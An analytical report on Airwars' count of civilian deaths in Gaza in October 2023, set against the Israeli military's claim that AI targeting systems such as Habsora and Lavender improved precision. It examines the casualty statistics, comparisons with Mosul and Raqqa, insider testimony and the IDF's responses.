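# Airwars' October 2023 Gaza civilian-harm findings and the claim that AI targeting improved precision

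## The report, the AI systems and the claim of precision

Airwars is a London-based non-profit that uses public sources to record civilian casualties of explosive weapons, incident by incident. In December 2024 it published *Patterns of harm analysis*, a study of the first 25 days of Israel's bombing of the Gaza Strip after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Airwars found that the bombing killed at least 5,139 civilians in that period, nearly four times as many as died in the deadliest month for civilians of any earlier war in its archive. Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), used AI-based software to help choose some of its targets in those weeks, and maintains that such software makes its strikes more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. Critics cite the casualty record to dispute that claim. Whether the record disproves it depends largely on what the IDF means by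 "accurate".

Chris Woods, a British journalist who had long investigated drone warfare, founded Airwars in 2014, according to Reason's *The War in Gaza Is Far Worse Than You Thought*. The group has followed the US-led air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria since that year, and by its own account its referrals started more than 70 per cent of the US military's investigations into civilian harm. Israeli officials had argued that civilian harm in Gaza was in line with other recent wars, or even compared well with them, and cited the campaign against Islamic State as one example. Airwars had recorded casualties from that campaign using the same method as in Gaza, so it could compare the two. It used the battles for Mosul and Raqqa as its main points of comparison and concluded that "by almost every metric" the harm in Gaza had no equal among the air campaigns of this century. Israeli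 officials also say that Hamas makes civilian deaths unavoidable by placing its forces among civilians, and a comparison of death tolls does not refute that defence.

### What Habsora and Lavender do

Israel built its targeting software to address a shortage of targets. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, writes in *Israel's Targeting AI* that in earlier wars the air force would run out of known targets within a few weeks, so in 2019 the government announced a directorate to compile them in advance. Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence branch, developed Habsora ("the Gospel" in English), which the IDF first used in combat in 2021. It searches surveillance data for signs of military use and recommends places to strike. Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation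 reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes one of the programs behind it, an image-recognition tool that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in half an hour.

The Israeli military promoted AI targeting for its speed from the beginning. *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (Boyle, 2024) quotes Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff in 2021, as saying that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year and that with AI it found 100 new ones a day. Human Rights Watch (2024), relying on press reports, says that Habsora recommends military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that intelligence analysts say the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

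According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person can become a target. It probably uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Programmers give an algorithm surveillance data on people the military already suspects, and it finds what they have in common. It then looks for the same traits in the rest of the population, whose status nobody has confirmed. Sharing a chat group with a suspect may raise a person's score, and so may repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which is common among civilians in a war.

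The IDF rejects this description. In its 3 April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Human Rights Watch, however, cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. This evidence makes the denial unlikely to be true but does not disprove it.

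The IDF (2024), in an account of its data tools first published in June 2024, describes a procedure in which people make the decisions at every stage. Habsora suggests a target, an analyst independently examines the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an estimate of the expected harm to civilians. Neither a suggestion from Habsora nor an entry in Lavender may be the sole ground for naming a target. But soldiers and intelligence officers have described much less thorough checks in the first weeks of the war.

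Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the IDF has let nobody examine the systems, as Sylvia (2025) points out in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*. The input data, selection criteria and error rates remain undisclosed. The number of targets that came from Habsora is also unclear. In early November 2023 the IDF gave a figure of 12,000 targets, which sources interpret differently. Dwoskin, as printed in the NZ Herald, describes it as the number of targets Habsora had helped to bomb. Boyle describes it as the number the whole targeting directorate had identified in 27 days. World Israel News' *With 12,000 terrorist positions struck, IDF using AI to locate Gaza targets* (2023) treats it as the total struck since the war began, and credits the AI-based "targets center" with 1,200 additional targets since the start of the ground operation. Depending on the reading, software contributed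 to nearly every strike in October or to only a fraction of them. If it contributed to only a fraction, the month's death toll would be weak evidence about AI.

After Habsora was first used in 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, reported that the IDF had kept no data on the candidate targets its analysts rejected. The system therefore had many examples of targets but lacked examples of what analysts had decided were not targets. Blaise Misztal of the institute told Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, that he hoped the IDF had since fixed this. A system with that gap in its training is likely to flag too many targets, leaving analysts to weed out the mistakes.

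Sylvia at first doubted that Habsora could do most of what the press reported. In February 2024, he wrote that it would have to take in data in many formats, assess the reliability of each item, combine the data with existing records and produce a finished target with an estimate of civilian casualties. That would put Habsora far ahead of anything other militaries had in the field. Commanders who distrusted AI would also insist on cross-checks by several human sources, which would reduce the time saved. He thought it more likely that software identified patterns and humans produced the targets, which is close to the IDF's account.

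By July Sylvia had partly changed his view. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* he wrote that later reports on Lavender had "challenged many assumptions", and he concluded that the IDF was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine its choice of targets. His original doubt still complicates both sides' arguments, because if Habsora is a modest sorting tool, it deserves little credit for precision or blame for the deaths. He inferred that the IDF, with its dense surveillance of Gaza and its stock of guided bombs, knew in advance roughly what each strike would do to civilians.

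### Three meanings of "precise"

A strike can be precise in some respects but not others. *Weapon accuracy* is how close a bomb lands to its aim point. *Identification accuracy* is how often a chosen target is what the attacker believes it to be. *Discrimination* is how far the harm falls on fighters rather than civilians. Sylvia's July article gives the example of the 2,000-pound bomb, which reliably hits its aim point when fitted with a guidance kit but has a lethal radius of hundreds of metres.

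Reason reports that the IDF dropped bombs of that weight on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 and killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed in the same strike. By that account, the IDF identified the right man and hit him, but the strike discriminated between combatants and civilians about as poorly as a strike can.

Software that recommends targets does not affect how close a bomb lands to its aim point. It might improve identification, but it can improve discrimination only if commanders use its output to spare people, for instance by calling off a strike when the forecast of civilian deaths is high. It therefore matters which kind of precision the IDF has claimed, and that has changed from one statement to the next.

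The IDF made little claim to precision in the first days of the war. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes its spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as saying on 9 October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". France 24's *Gaza aid worker deaths heighten scrutiny of Israel’s use of AI* (2024) gives a fuller quotation, in which he spoke of balancing accuracy against the scope of the damage before adding that "right now we're focused on what causes maximum damage". Neither version mentions AI, and although the fuller one is milder, both put damage ahead of accuracy.

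The claim about Habsora in this war dates from an IDF post of 2 November 2023. An unnamed spokesperson, quoted by Brumfiel, said the system produced targets for "precise attacks on infrastructures associated with Hamas", which caused "great damage to the enemy and minimal harm to those not involved". "Precise" could refer to the bombs or to the choice of targets. "Minimal harm to those not involved" is an unqualified claim that the attacks discriminated between Hamas and civilians, and Airwars' count bears most directly on this claim.

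By March 2024 the claim in circulation was narrower. Boyle, writing for the news agency AFP, reported the military's position that AI helped it "more accurately target militants", which is a claim about identification. The wording is AFP's paraphrase, and the IDF told the agency that it had no comment on its AI targeting systems. In its reply to the Guardian a month later, the IDF used the phrase "a high level of precision" to describe the accuracy of unguided bombs, which its pilots release at a point calculated by the aircraft's systems, but it did not credit AI with that accuracy.

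The IDF's June 2024 account, which it updated in October 2026, is again mostly about identification. The IDF says the tools make analysis "more precise" and reduce the risk of error. It mentions less harm to civilians only near the end, as a benefit of modern technology in general.

The broadest version of the claim after November 2023 appeared in the Washington Post on 29 December 2024, about two weeks after Airwars' report. The IDF told the Post that claims that its use of AI endangered lives were "off the mark". In the NZ Herald text, it argued that the process becomes more accurate as the military gets better at putting information together. It added that, if anything, the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". The IDF was claiming both better identification and better discrimination, but it gave no figure for either. In a statement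 to the Associated Press, which Fortune (2025) carried that February, it repeated the claim about identification, saying that the tools made the intelligence process "more accurate" and produced more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". It was more guarded about discrimination, saying that "many times in this war" the tools had managed to minimise civilian casualties, which is compatible with many other times when civilians were not spared.

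The weaker versions of the claim could be true alongside a very high death toll. If, to use invented figures, software cut the share of mistaken targets from 20 per cent to 10 while the number of strikes rose from 100 to 300, identification would improve but mistaken strikes would rise from 20 to 30. Any neighbours and relatives killed in the 270 strikes on correct targets would add to the toll.

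### How AI came into the argument

Airwars' report does not discuss AI or mention Habsora or Lavender, and Airwars did not examine how the IDF chose its targets. The most relevant passage covers more than 600 clips of air strikes that Israeli forces released in the first month to demonstrate the precision of their campaign. Airwars matched the footage to at least 17 incidents in which civilians died.

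A year earlier, on 30 November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call had named the AI system Habsora as one cause of the scale of the killing, citing current and former intelligence officers. The two outlets also blamed wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on expected civilian deaths, but did not try to say how much each of the three contributed.

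In December 2023 critics, including Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, cited the visible destruction as evidence against the precision claim. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies military technology, told Brumfiel that the attack appeared to aim at "maximum devastation" and asked how anyone could explain that if the system worked as the military said. By then two American researchers had estimated that the war had damaged or destroyed a third of Gaza's buildings. The destruction is poor evidence of whether the IDF identified targets correctly, since a flattened tower may or may not have had a Hamas office in it. It is better evidence of how much force the IDF was willing to use on each target. Early in 2024 Suchman went further and argued that the bombardment had shifted the case for AI targeting away from precision altogether, though the IDF still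 defended its precision in later statements.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Boyle that either the AI was as good as claimed and the IDF did not care about collateral damage, or the AI was not as good as claimed. This treats "good" as a single quality. A system might identify militants very well for commanders who had decided to accept many civilian deaths for each one, in which case the IDF's claim about identification would be true but its claim about minimal harm would be false.

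In the week the report came out, the American magazine Reason set Airwars' figures beside +972 Magazine's reporting that the IDF had used AI to generate long lists of targets, and a program called "Where's Daddy?" to strike Hamas members at home with their families. Reason concluded that Airwars' results were "consistent with that kind of strategy". They are, but a policy of bombing militants in their homes would kill families together whether software or human analysts had drawn up the list.

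## What Airwars counted in October 2023

Each incident in Airwars' record is one time and place at which sources say an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) describes how staff compile these records for Gaza. Arabic-speaking researchers look for local accounts of a strike and keep every source they find, regardless of its politics. Many names come from family Facebook pages that now list the dead, and from photographs of body bags labelled with names. Other staff review the file in English, and a geolocation team locates the site as precisely as it can. A single incident can take months to publish.

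Airwars then grades the evidence. It calls an incident "confirmed" if an armed force has accepted responsibility for the harm, "fair" if at least two sources credibly report the harm and name the force behind it, and "weak" if corroboration is missing. Where sources disagree about who was to blame, for example whether it was an Israeli bomb or a misfired Palestinian rocket, Airwars records a contested attribution. For Gaza, only one of the sources has to name the attacker for a grade of fair, because local sources rarely named Israel when everyone assumed it was responsible for the bombing.

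Airwars gives each incident a minimum and a maximum death toll, and the totals in its December 2024 report add up the minimums. People missing under rubble count only if a source says they died. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive lists an alleged Israeli strike that hit the al-Bahtini family home east of Gaza City at dawn on 21 October. Airwars estimates that it killed 23 to 34 civilians across three generations, and grades the incident "fair". It could identify only two or three of the dead as children, three as women and four or five as men. Even at the minimum toll, about half of the dead are not identified by age or sex.

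Airwars presumes that a victim was a civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a flag on a coffin, a photograph in uniform or a statement from an armed group. The attacker's word alone is not enough, partly because the US military has named people as militants and later had to correct itself. Airwars generally counts Hamas political officials as civilians too. If sources dispute a victim's status, Airwars leaves that victim out of its minimum counts of both civilians and militants. But it counts a fighter as a civilian if nobody publicly mentioned their membership in an armed group.

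When Airwars analysed the data in August 2024, it had published 606 incidents from 7 to 31 October 2023. Civilians died in 551 of them, and the other 55 caused only injuries. Airwars' minimum estimate of civilians killed in these incidents is 5,139, and its maximum is 6,668. About 200 more incidents from the same period were still awaiting publication. If those resemble the published ones, they would add roughly 1,700 deaths to the minimum.

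### Comparisons with Mosul and Raqqa

The deadliest month in Airwars' archive before the Gaza war was March 2017, when the US-led coalition was helping Iraqi forces to retake Mosul from Islamic State. Airwars' minimum for the coalition in Iraq that month is 1,470. Gaza's toll was 3.5 times as high, which Airwars rounds up to "nearly four times". The rounding is generous, but the Gaza figure covers 25 days and the Iraqi one 31, and per day the ratio is 4.3. (Reason put the Iraqi toll at a fifth of Gaza's. On Airwars' minimums it is 29 per cent.)

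Airwars counts 2,556 civilians killed over a little more than four months in Raqqa, the Syrian city that the coalition and its local allies took from Islamic State later in 2017. Responsibility for 956 of those deaths is contested, and Airwars attributes the other 1,600 to the coalition. Even the full count is half of Gaza's toll for October 2023, and it covers a period five times as long.

Airwars recorded at least 1,900 children killed in Gaza in October 2023. Its previous highest monthly count was 279, in Syria in January 2016, when most of the children died in incidents attributed to Russian bombing. Before this war, the most children it had recorded killed in one incident was 32, in a Syrian village in 2015. Five incidents in October 2023 killed more children than that, with the highest toll, 69, in Jabalia on 31 October.

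Differences in grading are unlikely to explain a gap this large. At the time, Airwars tracked 166 alleged coalition incidents in Iraq and Syria for March 2017, with between 1,782 and 3,471 alleged civilian deaths. The upper figure, which accepts every allegation at its highest estimate, is still well below the minimum for Gaza.

A more serious problem is that Airwars' figures for Mosul cover only the coalition and leave out people killed by Iraqi artillery or Islamic State. A 2017 Associated Press investigation, carried by VOA, found that between 9,000 and 11,000 people died in the nine-month battle, including at least 3,200 civilians killed by coalition or Iraqi air strikes, shells and mortars. There is no official count. A National Public Radio investigation cited by Airwars found 4,865 names on the city morgue's death certificates.

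Israel has compared its campaign to the battle of Mosul, as Axios' *Gaza civilian deaths outpacing those of other conflict zones* (2023) noted. On the AP's count, that battle killed about twice as many people as Airwars' minimum for October, but over nine months. That averages 1,000 to 1,200 deaths a month, less than a quarter of the number Airwars attributes to 25 days in Gaza. The average does not show Mosul's worst weeks, but the average pace of killing was higher in Gaza even though the Mosul count includes deaths caused by all sides.

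The claim about "any 21st century air campaign" is harder to support because Airwars has not recorded every such campaign. It left Ukraine out of the comparison because the authorities there control information too tightly for its method to work well.

The quality of information differed greatly between the wars Airwars compared. Sources had publicly identified 4 per cent of the victims in its Mosul data, against 90 per cent in Gaza. This difference most affects the children's share of the dead, which Airwars gives as at least 36 per cent in Gaza, 25 per cent in Raqqa and under 9 per cent in Mosul. Reason repeated the contrast with Mosul without qualification. Airwars says it worked from victims whose likely ages it could identify, but the 1,900 children it counted in Gaza are 37 per cent of all 5,139 deaths, so it appears to have divided by all deaths. If so, a child whose age no source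 mentioned counts among the dead but not among the children, which lowers the share. With 96 per cent of the victims unnamed, the Mosul figure probably reflects missing records more than an attack that spared children.

Gaza's population is a better comparison. Children make up a little under half of it, so if bombing killed people regardless of age, they would make up close to that share of the dead. The recorded share is lower. Some of the difference must come from children whose ages weren't recorded. The rest would mean that adults faced a higher risk, as they would if some of the dead were fighters. Nobody can tell from the published totals how much of the difference each explains.

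### Homes and families

Airwars found that at least 90 per cent of the 1,213 women it recorded, and 92 per cent of the 1,900 children, died in incidents that hit residential buildings. It gives no such figure for all victims, but those percentages come to about 1,090 women and 1,750 children, who together make up 55 per cent of the 5,139 dead. The share of all victims who died in such incidents must be higher, because some men and some people of unknown age and sex died in them too.

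Of all the victims Airwars counted, at least 4,557, or 88 per cent, died alongside at least one relative. For each named victim, an average of 14 family members died in the same incident, more than in any other conflict Airwars has documented, including the May 2021 war in Gaza. Airwars concedes that it has also identified more family names in this war than in any other.

That average is apparently taken over victims, which gives large families more weight. The typical lethal incident killed nine people, so it can't have killed a family of 15. If three strikes kill families of two, two and 20, the average family has eight members, but the average victim belongs to a family of 17. So most of the dead could have belonged to large family groups even if most strikes killed only a few people.

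Airwars' partial explanation is that extended families in October 2023 typically gathered in whichever apartment block or house they thought safest, so a strike on a home often killed many children at once. In 96 per cent of cases where a woman died, at least one child died in the same incident, compared with 75 or 76 per cent in Mosul and 68 per cent in Raqqa. The same bomb on the same house would have killed more people that month than in peacetime. The casualty record doesn't show whether planners allowed for the crowding.

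### Deaths per incident

Airwars also claims that Gaza was deadlier per incident, as well as in total. It takes this measure from Larry Lewis, an analyst who has advised the US State Department on civilian harm. In Just Security's *Israeli Civilian Harm Mitigation in Gaza*, Lewis argues that describing the risk to civilians requires both the percentage of attacks that harm them and the average harm in each incident that does, since a military may seldom harm civilians but kill dozens when it does. Multiplying the two numbers gives the average harm per attack. Airwars uses only the second number, and cites 65 incidents in Gaza in October 2023 in which at least 20 civilians died, compared with 26 in March 2017.

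That is 2.5 times as many, which Airwars describes as "nearly triple". But Gaza also had far more incidents of every size, so we need proportions, rather than the number of large incidents, to tell whether the typical incident was worse. The counts in this table are Airwars' own, and the averages and percentages are calculated from them.

| | Gaza, October 2023 | Iraq, March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal incidents | 551 | 85 |
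| Civilians killed (minimum) | 5,139 | 1,470 |
| Deaths per lethal incident | 9.3 | 17.3 |
| Incidents with 10 or more deaths | 195 (35%) | 46 (54%) |
| Incidents with 20 or more deaths | 65 (12%) | 26 (31%) |

March 2017 in Mosul was worse than October 2023 in Gaza on every proportional measure here. Airwars reaches the opposite conclusion because it writes that "just under a third" of incidents in Mosul that month killed more than ten people, compared with more than a third in Gaza. But by its own numbers, the Mosul share was 46 of 85, or 54 per cent. Somebody may have used the wrong column, since 26 of 85 is 31 per cent, or the calculation may have drawn on a larger set of about 140 incidents, including some with contested attribution. Airwars has put its incident records online with an annex to the report, so a recount could settle the point. Even if "just under a third" is right, the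 difference from Gaza's 35 per cent is too small to matter much.

Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive includes the attack of 17 March 2017 on the Mosul al-Jadida district, which killed at least 105 people, the highest confirmed civilian toll of any event in the war against Islamic State. Without that attack, the Iraqi average for the month would still be about 16.

Another dataset shows a similar pattern. The British group Action on Armed Violence counts casualties from English-language news reports. Its *Numbers of civilian deaths per airstrike in 2023 Gaza far higher* gives an average of 10.1 civilians killed per strike that harmed civilians in Gaza in October 2023. The figure is 20.7 for Mosul in March 2017 and 11.2 for Raqqa that August. The group suggested that Gaza's average was lower because deaths had gone uncounted or because Israeli strikes were more targeted. Its samples for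 the other cities are tiny, with 29 harmful strikes in Mosul and 40 in Raqqa.

I would not conclude from this that each strike on Mosul was deadlier, and neither dataset can bear that weight.

English-language reporters are more likely to notice a strike that kills 40 people than one that kills two. Airwars may also group deaths under one incident when it cannot establish their time or place, and it had much less detail for Mosul. Both effects would inflate the Iraqi average. Airwars' claim that Gaza was worse per incident is therefore unproven, and its published counts are some evidence against it. The claim was already circulating months before the report, when Arab News' *Gaza casualty figures in war's early stage accurate* (July 2024) quoted it as "per incident, more people dying than we've seen in any other campaign".

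The claim about the total still holds. Gaza in October 2023 had 6.5 times as many lethal incidents as Iraq in March 2017 and 0.54 times as many deaths per incident, so total deaths were 3.5 times as high. On these figures, the higher toll came entirely from the number of lethal incidents. That pattern could result from a faster supply of targets or from a decision to bomb more heavily using targets that analysts had found by hand.

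Lewis' other measure, the share of attacks that harm civilians, requires data that the IDF has not released. He therefore estimated civilian deaths per 100 attacks directly. He started from about 29,200 reported deaths by 20 February 2024, then subtracted the 12,000 fighters Israel said it had killed and an allowance for natural deaths. He divided the result by the 29,000 air strikes the IDF had reported and got 54 civilians killed per 100 attacks, though his figures give 53. For Raqqa he got 1.7 using the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths, and 7 using an Airwars estimate of 744.

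The large gap between the death rates in Gaza and Raqqa is less certain than it looks. Airwars later reported 1,600 uncontested deaths in Raqqa, which would raise the rate there to 15 deaths per 100 air strikes. Including contested deaths brings the total to 2,556 and would raise the rate to 24. Gaza's rate would then be two to four times Raqqa's, rather than the eight times Lewis found. However, artillery killed some of the people counted in Raqqa, and Lewis's count of attacks omits artillery fire. Militaries may also define a "strike" differently. In Mosul, the coalition reported some 1,250 strikes that used more than 29,000 munitions, or about 23 per strike.

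### Why the militant figures give no ratio

Airwars found public evidence that a militant had died in only 26 of the 606 incidents. Those 26 incidents killed at least 522 civilians and between 32 and 60 militants. DeCamp (2024), in *Airwars Finds Israel Killed Over 5000 Civilians in Gaza in October 2023*, divided the 5,139 civilians killed in all the incidents by the militant figures and got ratios of about 85 to 1 and 160 to 1. Al-Quds' *Israel killed more than 5,000 civilians in Gaza in October 2023* (2024) printed the same calculation. Hasnain, in the social media post *Airwars Gaza Patterns of Harm*, gave a ratio of 99 to 1.

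None of these figures is the ratio of civilians to fighters killed in Gaza, because Airwars by design excludes the most discriminating attacks, those that killed militants and harmed no civilian. Its presumption of civilian status also means that it counts unidentified fighters as civilians. Suppose that 50 strikes each kill only one fighter, and another 50 each kill one fighter and two civilians. The true ratio is 1 to 1. If public sources identify five of the fighters in the second group, Airwars' method would yield 145 civilians and five militants, or 29 to 1.

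The possible error is very large even within the recorded incidents. Of the counted civilians, 2,026 were men or people of unknown age and sex. If all of them had been fighters, which is certainly false, the ratio of civilians to fighters would be about 1.5 to 1. The finding that 82 per cent of the children died in strikes on residential sites where no militant was publicly reported killed is also uncertain, because a militant's death may have gone unreported or the intended target may have survived.

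Israel's own ratio of civilians to combatants killed is no better documented. Fabian reports in *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* that the IDF said before the ceasefire of October 2025 that it had killed at least 22,000 combatants in Gaza, and that officials spoke throughout the war of two to three civilians killed for each combatant.

### Checks on the death records

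There is stronger evidence that the people on the lists did die. The Irish Examiner's *Nearly 3,000 Palestinians killed in first days of Gaza war named* reported that in July 2024 Airwars published the names of 2,993 victims from almost 350 incidents in the first 17 days of the war. Airwars compared these names with the first list from Gaza's Health Ministry, which answers to the Hamas-run government, and found that 75 per cent of the names Palestinians had reported publicly were also on the ministry's list (The National, 2024).

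If the ministry had invented its list, hardly any of the names posted online would have appeared on it, but three-quarters did. Mike Spagat, who studies war casualties at Royal Holloway, University of London, said that neither list was complete and that the overlap was strong validation for both. The overlap also suggests that the ministry was missing people. If the names posted online are a fair sample of the dead, the ministry's list of about 7,000 covers three-quarters of the dead, which implies a true toll nearer 9,300.

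Epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine later gathered their own social media data and found a lower overlap of 54 per cent, or 1,721 of 3,190 names, according to an extract Airwars published. Their paper in *The Lancet* in January 2025 estimated that the official count had missed about 40 per cent of deaths from violence, which would make the real number about 70 per cent higher. These checks concern whether people died and cannot establish who was a civilian, because the ministry's records do not distinguish civilians from combatants.

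Israel disputed the ministry's totals for most of the war. On 29 January 2026 a senior military official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that the IDF believed about 70,000 people had died in Gaza, close to the ministry's figure of 71,667. The official said the military was still working out how many of the dead had belonged to armed groups. The next day the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani said that the reports "do not reflect official IDF data" (Camino Gonzalez, *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*, 2026). The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026) treated this as a denial, though Shoshani offered no other number. The ministry's count has since passed 74,000 (ABC News, *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000*, 2026).

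## What insiders and the Israeli military say about the use of AI

Airwars' figures show where people died, but not why the IDF chose to bomb those places. Outsiders know about its reasons mainly from soldiers who have spoken to reporters, nearly all anonymously, and from the IDF itself, which has published its procedures but almost no data on how it applied them. Each soldier saw only part of the process, and the IDF, which can see all of it, is defending its own conduct.

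### The two +972 investigations

Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based his November 2023 investigation of Habsora on conversations with seven unnamed current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The former members could explain how the army compiles targets, but they may not have seen how officers used the lists that October. One source told +972 Magazine that when a three-year-old girl died in her home, someone in the army had decided that her death was acceptable. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," the source said. If that was generally true, most of the deaths were not mistakes, and software that made fewer mistakes would not have prevented them.

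Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report exposes the role of AI in Israel’s targeting of civilians* quotes another source, who had worked in the division that prepares targets. This person said that analysts followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and believed that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on better-placed sources, six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that the army relied almost completely on the Lavender system in the first weeks, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had general permission to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly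 to check that the target was a man. The army accepted this even though it knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's choices were errors.

At 20 seconds each, one officer working 40-hour weeks could review all 37,000 names in just over five weeks. Nobody could do the independent examination that the IDF's procedures require in 20 seconds, and a check on the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian. A 10 per cent error rate across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. But not everyone on the list was targeted in a strike, and the 20-second figure comes from one person describing their own work. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant, since the sources said Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

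### Strikes on families at home

The six officers also said that the army systematically attacked these men in their houses, usually at night with their families present, because they were easiest to find there. The "Where's Daddy?" program tracked the men and alerted the army when they got home. One officer, identified as A., told Abraham that the IDF bombed Hamas members in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option".

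This practice would produce the pattern in Airwars' record, in which 88 per cent of the dead died alongside a relative. A bomb that brings down a house kills whoever is inside, including the target's children, even when it hits the right house. If Lavender has marked the wrong man, everyone who dies is a civilian. The bomb may also fall after the right man has left, killing only his family and neighbours. The directors of the 2026 documentary *NAZA* say that in many cases the target turned out not to have been there.

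The deaths of relatives together don't prove that the IDF preferred to strike suspects at home, because families were sheltering together in October 2023 and a strike on a tunnel under their building would also have killed them together. The IDF told the Guardian that it rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", which is narrower than denying that it preferred to strike suspects at home. In the same reply, it said that a member of an armed group is a lawful target, without limiting this to men who were fighting at the time.

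### The order allowing 20 civilian deaths

Even in Abraham's account, a name from Lavender was not enough to launch a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that one of his sources called the bombing "subject to an examination of collateral damage". So strikes depended as much on how many civilian deaths officers would accept as on Lavender's list.

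Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* summarises a New York Times investigation of that number, published on 26 December 2024. According to the summary, the Israeli military changed its rules within hours of the Hamas attack so that a strike on a fairly low-ranking Hamas member could endanger up to 20 civilians. The Times showed the effect using Airwars' data, which it said documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as Airwars had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere.

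The figure of 136 incidents with at least 15 deaths does not fit well with the totals Airwars published two weeks earlier, of 195 incidents with at least ten deaths and 65 with at least 20. Together, these figures would mean that 71 incidents killed between 15 and 19 people and only 59 killed between 10 and 14, although smaller incidents are normally more common. The Times may have used a larger set of incidents or a higher estimate of deaths.

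In its reply, the IDF (2025) denied giving any "sweeping authority" to endanger 20 civilians in each strike. It said its regulations require approval from a higher level of command when the forecast harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold. Below the threshold, it said, the commander must still decide whether the expected harm is excessive for that target. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF's October 2026 statement on the film likewise denied that its directives had ever granted "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

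Both sides accept that numerical limits existed. They disagree about whether officers treated a forecast below the limit as permission to strike. In a July 2024 article for RUSI, Sylvia noted that the US military had used a similar limit in Iraq and Afghanistan, though Western militaries tolerated far fewer deaths. He doubted that lawyers had rigorously examined every Israeli strike, given how many there were, and thought that their advice might sometimes have done no more than confirm that the forecast was within the limit.

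The IDF also said it had never authorised a strike aimed only at a single Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It added that it had attacked senior figures who were with other militants at important military sites, despite the possibility of many casualties. The Jabalia strike that killed Ibrahim Biari could be one of these attacks. Airwars' record of it lists 12 to 24 militants killed as well as the civilians.

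The looser rules are a rival explanation for October's toll. By Airwars' minimum counts, 486 of the 551 lethal incidents, or 88 per cent, killed fewer than 20 civilians. Strikes that identified the right man and stayed within a limit of 20 could have caused most of these incidents, even if the software worked correctly. The order also changed overnight, whereas the IDF had been using Habsora since 2021.

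But the two explanations can both be true. Suppose that analysts working by hand find 10 militants at home, each with eight relatives, and that software finds 100 such men. If officers may endanger only five civilians per strike, they can't bomb any house on either list. If they may endanger 20, they can bomb every house, killing 80 relatives with the handmade list or 800 with the software's. In this invented case, the looser rule alone causes 80 deaths, the software alone causes none, and the other 720 deaths require both.

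The Times article also gives limited support to the reporting on Lavender. According to the IDF's reply, the article said that in some units a man counted as a confirmed militant "if he was simply listed on Lavender". The IDF objected that this came from three officers out of more than a hundred people interviewed. It said that it knew of no such cases, that any such case would breach its rules, and that the three might not have known about later checks. The three officers' accounts suggest that some units did this, but not that the whole army did.

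### *NAZA* and the dispute over its witnesses

Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. The title is Hebrew shorthand for a collateral damage estimate. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026, and The Guardian, which produced it, put it online for free on 7 December. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and concealed their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation.

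Some of this testimony had already appeared in the directors' reports for +972, Local Call and the Guardian, so the film does not independently confirm those investigations. Adding its 24 witnesses to the seven and six in the earlier investigations would probably count some people twice. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham has said his sources include whistleblowers and people who speak openly because they think everything Israel did in the war was justified. Those who approve of the campaign have little motive to discredit it, though they might exaggerate their own part in it.

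In the film described in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), one officer says that in hundreds of cases he knew families were going about their lives, with the television on or a baby crying, and then approved the house for bombing. Another describes the campaign as "mass killing on an industrial scale". According to the IDF, one interviewee puts the permitted civilian toll at 20 for a junior militant and 200 for a senior commander.

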